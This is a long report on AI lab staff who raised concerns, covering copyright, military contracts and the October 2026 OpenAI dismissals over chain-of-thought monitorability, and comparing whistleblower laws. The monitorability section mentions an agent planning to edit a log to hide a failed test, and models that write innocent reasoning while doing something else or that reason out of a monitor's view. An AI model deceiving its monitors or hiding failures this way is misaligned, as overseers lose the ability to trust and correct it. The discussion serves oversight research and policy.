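Suchir Balaji, who spent nearly four years as a researcher at OpenAI and left in August 2024, objected to how the company had obtained its training data. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the original. Balaji had at first assumed that training a model qualified. In an essay that October, he argued that it mostly did not, because a chatbot can compete with the sources it learned from. For example, a programmer who asks ChatGPT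 a question no longer visits the website where volunteers answered it, so the site loses a reader even if ChatGPT never repeats a sentence from it. OpenAI responded that it trained on publicly available data in ways protected by fair use and long-standing precedents. Balaji died in November 2024. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute.

Courts have since given Balaji's argument mixed support. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Two days after that ruling, another judge in the same court decided for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that in many cases such evidence would probably make training without permission unlawful. His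 opinion is close to Balaji's reasoning, though higher courts may disagree with both judges.

### Military and surveillance contracts

In 2018, Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments that share their values protect national security.

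In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to put Anthropic's models to "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, despite a threat to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own deal on the day the Pentagon's deadline expired and said it had kept the same limits, although some analysts thought the wording left large gaps. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March. She supported national security work in principle but said the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy.

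Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent several months trying to prevent a similar deal there. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he began in January, after federal immigration agents shot two people dead and he learned that their agencies bought Google's cloud services through other firms. He wrote to the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but none replied. He reasoned that Google would not miss 100 ordinary engineers but might listen to ten people it could not easily replace, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots.

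Dean publicly backed Anthropic in a court brief. Turner doubts that Dean used his influence to stop Google's own deal, but cannot know what Dean said in private. Turner drafted a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and methods of oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. Google signed the deal in late April. Turner resigned over the contract, which by his account did not restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance and was weaker than OpenAI's. Dean left in August to found a company, and no public evidence connects his departure to the contract.

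Turner admits that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations, but he also published his emails, which are better evidence. They show that months before the decision, he raised a specific objection with the people who could act on it and proposed an alternative. Google had therefore been warned, though it may have disagreed with him.

Staff seem to have lost leverage over military work since 2018, though two cases are a small sample. Google lost little by giving up one drone contract then, but a refusal in 2026 might have brought it the same threats that Anthropic faced.

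### OpenAI's ethics post

Chloé Bakalar, formerly Meta's chief ethicist, joined OpenAI as its AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. She worked on how to develop models ethically, how people relate to them and whether machines might be conscious. She was the company's only dedicated ethicist and nobody had replaced her, according to a person familiar with her role cited in the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. OpenAI does not appear to have named a successor since.

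OpenAI said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams deal with it. Bakalar had similarly said at a recent conference that no single person should serve as the moral centre of an AI developer. Spreading responsibility can work if each team has a binding duty, but OpenAI did not say who now decides when two teams disagree. Bakalar declined to comment on why she left, so her exit is not evidence of a dispute.

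### Whether social harms get less follow-up

The record on staffing doesn't support the frequent criticism that labs act on catastrophic risk and neglect harms to ordinary people. OpenAI also closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that in early 2026 it dissolved a seven-person team devoted to its mission of benefiting humanity. That team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in the same few weeks as Bakalar, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* rightly cautions that nothing shows they left for the same reason.

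The law is not stricter about catastrophic risks than about other harms. Discrimination, privacy and copyright law existed long before chatbots. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors was 1,500 times the maximum fine for a violation under California's law on frontier labs. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to record the models' energy use, though not to publish it.

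The claim is much more accurate for the labs' own rules. Their safety frameworks commit them to act if a model gives too much help with a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic also test models for social bias, for example by checking whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. But their frameworks don't set a score on these tests that would delay a launch, or a limit on emissions or job losses. Google DeepMind's framework is a partial exception, because it has included a capability level for harmful manipulation since September 2025. The outside evaluators that OpenAI announced in November 2026 study how models misbehave, and none of them is assigned to study who loses from a product.

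Part of the reason is probably that a lab can test before release whether a model would help someone make a virus, while the model's effect on wages depends on what thousands of employers do afterwards. Existing law may also lead executives to treat discrimination and copyright as matters for the legal department. Money also matters. Delaying a model for safety is expensive, but a lab that finds a dangerous capability can add safeguards and then sell the model. Hitzig and Turner objected to the sale itself, and only different terms would have satisfied them.

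## Dismissals that staff call retaliation

Google said it dismissed Margaret Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct, while her lawyers pointed to the concerns she had raised about race and gender. OpenAI has had three similar disputes since 2024, over Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ryan Beiermeister, and the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. These disputes are about motive, because retaliation means punishing a worker for raising a concern, and a person who raises a concern may also have broken a rule. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

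### Leopold Aschenbrenner, April 2024

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. In his own account, which thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier written a memo about protecting the company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithmic secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. He sent the memo to the board after a major security incident. He says human resources gave him an official warning for doing so and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

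The alleged leak was a brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers six months before his dismissal. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that there were three researchers and that he maintains the document was harmless. Before dismissing him, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and his actions during the board crisis. He also says someone told him that the security memo he had written was the reason for "a firing and not a warning", which thezvi took as an admission of retaliation.

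If the quotation is accurate, that is a fair reading. It would mean that an employee who had shared the same document but never written to the board would have kept his job. The usual argument about secrecy wouldn't justify the dismissal, because directors are entitled to know how well the company protects its models. But Aschenbrenner is the only source for the quotation, and no recording or letter has come out to support it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

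### Ryan Beiermeister, January 2026

Beiermeister, an OpenAI executive, lost her job within weeks of objecting to the planned launch of ChatGPT's erotic mode and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

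Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, present the case as part of a pattern but accept that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. We would also expect a lack of proof if OpenAI's reason were true. The timing is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because a safety executive objects to launches as part of the job, so almost any dismissal would come within weeks of some objection.

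The public record does not show when the man complained, whether he had a stake in the launch, or whether anyone independent of her managers heard her side, all of which would help in judging the dismissal. OpenAI has a better reason for silence here than in the other two cases, because the details would also expose an employee who says he was a victim.

### What the three researchers wanted to keep

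The October 2026 dismissals followed an argument about whether people will still be able to read how AI models reason. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Monitorability is how well a person or another program can tell from that text what a model is doing and why. For example, if an agent writes that it will edit a log to hide a failed test, a monitor can catch it before it acts. Much of what investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack came from such text, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

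Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve this view into models' decisions. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors. Researchers have not established that the written reasoning fully reflects how a model reaches its answer, and poor training could teach a model to write an innocent explanation while it does something else. But the main alternative, studying a model's internal workings directly, has so far produced few practical ways to supervise models.

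The dispute intensified over GPT-6 Astra, which uses recurrent depth. A conventional language model passes information once through a stack of layers, writes a token (a word or part of one) and starts again. With recurrent depth, information from a later layer returns to an earlier one, so the model does more work before writing each token. A model that uses 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, and would need less memory. But more of its reasoning may happen where nobody can read it.

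OpenAI's system card reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Understanding AI also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded 20% of the time, for instance, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks all of Astra's reasoning is hidden, but it is less relevant to the system card, which concerns how well monitors can follow the model in practice, or to the worry that later models will loop much more. Pachocki said he was worried about monitorability too, so the two sides mainly disagreed about how far OpenAI had already gone and what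 it should promise.

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version of the proposal without company secrets.

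All three had also spoken out publicly. Wang had signed the summer's letter on slowing AI development, and Balesni had said the chance that AI kills everyone was above 10%. In a post that thezvi reproduced, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### The search for a leak

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI announced internally that it was looking for the source. The Wall Street Journal's account, which Hindustan Times reprinted, describes what followed:

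1. The security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.
2. Investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker, and asked to see messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
3. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear.
4. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. This was on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal.

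The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt, who now works at METR, denies leaking any to The Information. In its published statements, OpenAI has accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, but not of being the source for The Information.

They say they were given different explanations. Korbak wrote that someone told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." OpenAI had assigned him to help with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to work on it. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked its secrets.

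Wang says she was given a different reason, that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove the access nearly a year earlier, and that the inbox was mixed in with her own on her phone. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, the only reason Wang says she was given was either incomplete or not the real one.

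The disappearing messages count against Korbak and Balesni to some extent. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, and Korbak had an approved channel in the company's Slack, where he also talked to Greenblatt. An investigator cannot tell whether messages that have disappeared were harmless. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. The spokeswoman said the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

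### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The three wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and published the letter on Thursday 8 October. They said the dismissals left them worried that norms inside OpenAI were shifting, and made three recommendations:

- OpenAI must keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors, and must not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it.
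- It must preserve the monitorability of its frontier models. The letter added that as long as labs rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
- It must continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

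OpenAI's research leaders replied in a note the next morning. They wrote that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", that they generally kept employment matters private, and that a public exchange would not resolve anything. They praised the three researchers' work and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. A memo to staff had already said that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations.

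As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI would have expressed support for all three recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. According to the note, preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, "including from OpenAI", but the note contained no promise to stop developing designs that weaken monitorability. OpenAI signed agreements with outside assessors in November, but they gave the assessors much less than the employee-like access it had promised.

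### Model secrets and private personnel files

OpenAI has a serious reason to protect its model designs. A rival that copied Astra's main idea could save months of work, and the idea might fit into a few sentences. Once a design leaks, the company can't make it secret again. Concern about spying was also high because the police had recently arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic likewise cited the risk of leaks when it kept model architecture from METR's embedded staff.

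The researchers' safety concern was about a design feature that was itself secret, and they wanted an agreement between companies, which nobody can negotiate without talking to outsiders. An employee could discuss the general danger of looped models without revealing whether Astra was one, but it is easy to misjudge how much can be said, and a suspicious employer may not accept that the employee kept the secret.

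OpenAI also has decent reasons not to publish personnel details, which could embarrass the people dismissed, identify witnesses or invite a lawsuit, and thezvi, who mostly sided with the researchers, accepted that there may be legal, ethical and practical obstacles. But privacy does not explain why the company, according to the three, gave them nothing in writing. It could have given each of them a letter and let them decide whether to publish it.

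### The facts that would settle the disputes

Four things would help distinguish retaliation from discipline for misconduct. Timing shows whether the punishment followed the employee's concern or the alleged offence. Written reasons record the company's explanation before the company can change it. If other employees did the same thing and kept their jobs, the stated offence is probably not the whole explanation. An independent reviewer could read evidence that the company won't publish.

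| Evidence | Aschenbrenner | Beiermeister | Korbak, Balesni and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warning over the board memo came before the dismissal; the alleged leak was six months old | Within weeks of her objection; date of the complaint against her not public | Weeks after the Astra article, during a months-long campaign on monitorability |
| Written reasons | None public | None public, though OpenAI has named an offence | None, according to the three |
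| Comparable staff | Not public | Not public | Investigators called in others; what happened to them is not public |
| Independent review | None public | None public | None public |

Aschenbrenner's case has the most direct evidence of retaliation, provided that his quotation is accurate. Beiermeister's could go either way.

In the October case, the timing fits a leak investigation somewhat better than a plan to punish critics. OpenAI had tolerated harsh public criticism from all three and had given Korbak a sensitive role. It began its inquiry only after the Astra article, and it questioned other people too. Yet a company can use a real investigation to get rid of employees it already finds inconvenient, and the explanation Wang received makes it harder to believe that OpenAI was only following the evidence.

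Balesni raised a third possibility. He wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The two sides may also be describing the same conduct in different terms. Korbak and Balesni's safety work consisted largely of talking to outsiders, so OpenAI could honestly believe that it dismissed them for handling information carelessly with outsiders, while they believe that they lost their jobs for doing safety work. In that case the dispute depends on what OpenAI had authorised. The best evidence would be the emails and messages in which OpenAI gave Balesni permission to speak to Greenblatt, which neither side has published.

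Later in October, OpenAI told reporters that it had found a "pattern of misconduct", a broader accusation than mishandling information. It again gave no details, so this accusation is no easier to check.

### What has happened since

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups, and asked it to promise not to do so. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

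The letter also relayed a claim from The New York Times that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees reportedly told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. Nothing suggests that OpenAI punished the two employees, but it appears to have ignored their concern.

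The lawmakers could not force OpenAI to reply, because their party was in the minority. That changes on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the investigation file and question under oath the people who made the decision.

None of the three researchers appears to have filed a lawsuit. California's suit of 16 November blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that, in the attorney general's words, puts growth "over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit is about the attack, so a court could decide it without ruling on why OpenAI dismissed anyone. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material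 and heavily redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). If that is accurate, a congressional committee might also have trouble getting the file.

OpenAI has not published the general rules on outside contact that the letter requested. Its November terms with Apollo Research, which list approved employees, come closest. They set a clear rule, but only for one project, and it is stricter than the open dialogue the three former employees had in mind. All three criticised the arrangement. In a post that thezvi quoted, Balesni recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's promise, and "Nobody had a good answer".

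### Whether the dismissals silenced anyone else

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because of what happened to someone else, whatever the company's motive was. Suppose OpenAI dismissed the three for a serious offence that it cannot describe. A colleague who wants to tell an auditor about a bad test result still doesn't know what the offence was, so she can't be sure of avoiding it. Understanding AI adds that a company that had retaliated would have every reason to deny it, so OpenAI's denial offers her little reassurance.

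There is little direct evidence that the dismissals have made staff afraid to speak up. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak's statement is more useful because it reports what colleagues said, while Wang's is a prediction. But OpenAI had just dismissed both of them, and none of the colleagues Korbak described has spoken publicly. Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, thought the dismissals would chill any dissent. Girish Sastry, also a former employee, accused OpenAI of repeatedly giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Both were judging from the company's history.

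Thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals. OpenAI's researchers argue freely on X, so this silence is probably the best evidence, apart from what the three themselves have said, that staff were afraid to speak. But they may also have followed legal advice, known too little to comment or thought that the company was right.

The dismissals did not stop all talk with outsiders. Axios found more than 20 people willing to discuss the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic for its November report. But people who speak anonymously to a reporter may do so because they no longer trust the open routes for dissent. David Robinson published his attack on OpenAI's culture two days after the dismissals, but he had already resigned and had no job there to lose.

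Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. OpenAI could publish the number of reports to its hotline before and after October, or let an outside body survey its staff anonymously. Apollo could report how many employees who weren't on the approved list tried to contact it. The next public letter on AI risk will also provide a rough test. Wang guessed that 8–10% of all employees at frontier labs had signed July's letter. If far fewer OpenAI employees sign the next one by name, with no similar fall at other labs, that would suggest that people at OpenAI had become more afraid to speak.

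## Which concerns the law and company policies protect

An employee who loses her job for raising a true and serious concern may still have no legal claim. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that the law does not forbid. She has to show that she made a protected disclosure, a report for which the law bars her employer from punishing her, and that depends on how the law answers six questions:

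- Who can claim protection? A law may cover every worker, only people in certain jobs, or contractors and former staff as well.
- What can they report? Many laws cover only breaches of the law, while some also cover dangers.
- Whom can they tell? The same words may have protection in a letter to a regulator and none in an email to a journalist.
- How sure do they have to be? Most laws require a reasonable belief, one that a sensible person with the same knowledge could hold even if it turned out to be wrong.
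- Who has to prove what? Employers seldom admit to retaliation, so a lot depends on which side loses when the evidence is unclear.
- What does a successful claimant get? It could be her job back, lost pay, damages or only her legal costs.

Suppose a tester at a large lab in California finds that a model due for release in two weeks gives expert help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. Her manager keeps the launch date and adds a filter that blocks the most obvious requests. She thinks the filter is useless and reports the flaw to the authorities. A month later the lab dismisses her and cites the fact that she copied test files to her own laptop.

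### California's SB 53

The tester's best protection is the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

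SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester qualifies. An engineer who builds the app around the model and hears about the flaw from a colleague probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers.

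The objection is a good one, but it matters less for reports of lawbreaking. An older section of California's labour code already protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, and SB 53 explicitly preserves that right for staff outside the covered group. The engineer would therefore be protected if she reported that the lab had broken SB 53, but not if she reported a release that was dangerous yet legal, the case the Right to Warn signatories cared about most.

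Covered employees can report two kinds of concern. The first is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

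The virus fits this definition well. The lab's best defence would be that its model only repeated what anyone could find elsewhere, because the law excludes information publicly available in a substantially similar form. Many other harms fall outside the definition. If a chatbot encouraged 200 vulnerable people to hurt themselves in separate conversations, that would not count as a single incident, and it is not on the list. The law also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so it would have done little to protect someone in Alex Turner's position who objected to a military contract.

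The second kind of report concerns violations of SB 53's own transparency rules, and it does not require anyone to be in danger. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they must publish a report on a new frontier model's risks no later than its release. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The catastrophic threshold applies to reports of danger but not to reports of these violations, which Sayidali and colleagues left out when they wrote that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above that threshold. If the lab's framework says that it will not release a model with the tester's result and the lab releases it anyway, she can report the violation without estimating how many people might die. A vaguely worded framework would give her much less to report.

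She can take either kind of report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list. She needs "reasonable cause" for her belief, but the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide requires only good faith. The lab must update her monthly on its investigation and share reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom she accuses.

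The rules of proof favour her considerably. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, but it need not be the only reason. The lab must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Suppose the judge concludes that her report played a part, but there is a 60% chance the lab would have dismissed her over the laptop alone. She would lose if she had to prove that the lab would not have dismissed her without the report, but under SB 53 she wins because 60% is well short of clear and convincing.

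A court can also order the lab to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. If she wins, the court can make the lab pay her legal fees. SB 53 doesn't set a sum for damages, but she can still seek whatever other laws allow.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring labs to tell staff about their rights. Nobody outside the government can yet say how much employees use it. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual report on the disclosures the office has reviewed.

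### Existing federal law and the SEC rule

Outside California, the tester would probably have much less protection. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of danger, but only from government employees. Congress has otherwise protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy (1978) and, later, the airlines among the industries covered. No such law exists for AI. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's also covers dangers to the public, as Sayidali and colleagues noted.

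The nearest substitutes come from financial law. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, staff of listed companies may be protected if they report shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. So if the tester's lab were listed and had told investors that it never released a model with this flaw, she might have a claim. If it had told them nothing on the subject, she would struggle to bring a securities case over a public health danger. Google and Meta employees can already use this route, and OpenAI and Anthropic employees could once their companies go public.

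The 2024 complaint against OpenAI was based on SEC Rule 21F-17, which bars silencing agreements. Two features of the rule matter for AI labs.

First, an agreement's wording alone can break the rule. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that warned witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss them without the legal department's approval, although the SEC knew of no one the form had stopped. OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity would therefore be a weak defence under this rule.

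Second, the rule applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements in which staff gave up any right to a whistleblower award. The complaint against OpenAI alleged something very similar.

But the rule only protects communication with the SEC about securities. It wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from forbidding former staff to tell a newspaper that its models were unsafe. The SEC also enforces the rule by fining companies, so the rule alone would not get a dismissed tester her job back. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this applies only to people who had already reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager first, as most would, could lose that protection.

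Federal trade secret law also offers limited protection. Since 2016, it has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. Like most of the laws above, it doesn't help a tester whose concern is not about lawbreaking.

### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

The tester would be better protected if she worked at the lab's office in Paris or Dublin. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, consumer protection and privacy. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the directive to breaches of that act as well. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues who help someone make a report.

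The directive covers breaches of EU law and conduct that defeats that law's purpose, so a danger that involves neither is not covered. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health and safety. A lab that ignores a grave danger will often be breaking this rule. The tester can report a breach before the launch if it is very likely to happen.

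Legal protection is less clear for employees who report accidents inside a lab. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain whether an employee could have relied on it to report the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face breach.

Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employee can report to her employer or go straight to a public authority. The EU's AI Office opened its own channel in November 2025, which accepts anonymous reports. The directive also protects disclosures to the press in some circumstances, for example if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months or the public faces imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor the pending federal bill would protect disclosures to the press. The Right to Warn letter had asked for a similar protection.

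The directive also requires less proof from her. She has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had proper grounds. In California she would first need evidence linking the report to her dismissal, though a short gap between the two might help to provide it.

Member states must offer compensation and temporary relief, but they decide the details, so what she would receive depends on the country. The directive would probably do little for most staff at the leading labs, because they work in the United States, whose courts decide their employment disputes.

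### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create whistleblower protections specifically for AI workers throughout the United States. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer whose business affects commerce. That includes workers outside frontier labs and safety teams, such as the app engineer whom SB 53 leaves out.

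Under the bill, a worker could report an "AI violation", which is either any breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the second part the most important in the bill, because an employee could report a danger without identifying a law that her employer had broken.

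The phrase comes from the law for government employees, so courts have interpreted it for decades. They consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be, and they have not required a catastrophe. In 2010 a federal appeals court accepted that the former head of the US Park Police had met the standard when she linked a shortage of patrols on a parkway to more traffic accidents. A general statement that a lab's culture had deteriorated would presumably not meet the standard, because it identifies no particular harm.

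Under the bill, a worker could also report any security lapse that might let somebody steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about protecting the company's models from spies would fit this provision better than anything in SB 53. The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, and to people inside the company with the power to act on them.

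A dismissed worker would first complain to the Labor Department. If it had not ruled within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill's rules of proof come from the airline workers' law and are much like California's. A worker who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If the tester earned $400,000 a year and waited 18 months, the doubled pay would come to $1.2 million before interest. An employment contract could not waive these rights or require private arbitration.

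Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as allowing six years to make a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. For the earlier complaint to the Labor Department, the bill adopts the airline law's procedures, which allow only 90 days. A worker who took a year to recover and find a lawyer might already have missed the deadline for that complaint.

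### Gaps that supporters see in the bill

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) compared the bill with the best existing laws. They work with the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports the bill, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak.

They objected most to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which appears in no earlier federal whistleblower law. In their view, a worker would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had responded badly to it. The tester's lab would argue that its filter was an appropriate response. This is a fair worry, but the bill reduces the problem by also protecting reports of conduct that a worker "reasonably believes" is a violation. The tester would need good reasons to think the filter inadequate, and getting around it in ten minutes would probably be enough. Still, deleting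 the phrase would make the law easier to use without harming the public.

The bill also does not cover breaches of state law, and most of the new rules for frontier labs are state laws. An employee who reported a violation of SB 53's transparency rules might have no claim under the bill unless the same facts also involved a danger or a breach of federal law.

These protections also leave a gap for outside evaluators. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic may see as much as an employee does, but Anthropic does not employ her, and METR often takes no payment from the labs it examines. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They point out that a similar gap badly weakened Sarbanes-Oxley's protections. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary,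 and Congress later had to amend the law.

Double back pay might also leave out much of what a lab employee stands to lose. Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth far more to his family than a year's salary, and courts have not settled how whistleblower laws treat unvested shares. A foreign researcher could lose her visa along with her job. The proposed amendments would cover both equity and immigration status. They would also let courts grant relief before a case ended, as SB 53 already does.

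One proposal, which is harder to support than the others, would presume retaliation whenever an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer could show otherwise. This would have helped someone like Ryan Beiermeister, whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objections. But safety employees routinely report dangers as part of their job, so the presumption would apply to nearly all of their dismissals, including justified ones. The rules already require employers to meet a high standard of proof once there is some evidence linking the punishment to the report.

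### What Congress had done by December 2026

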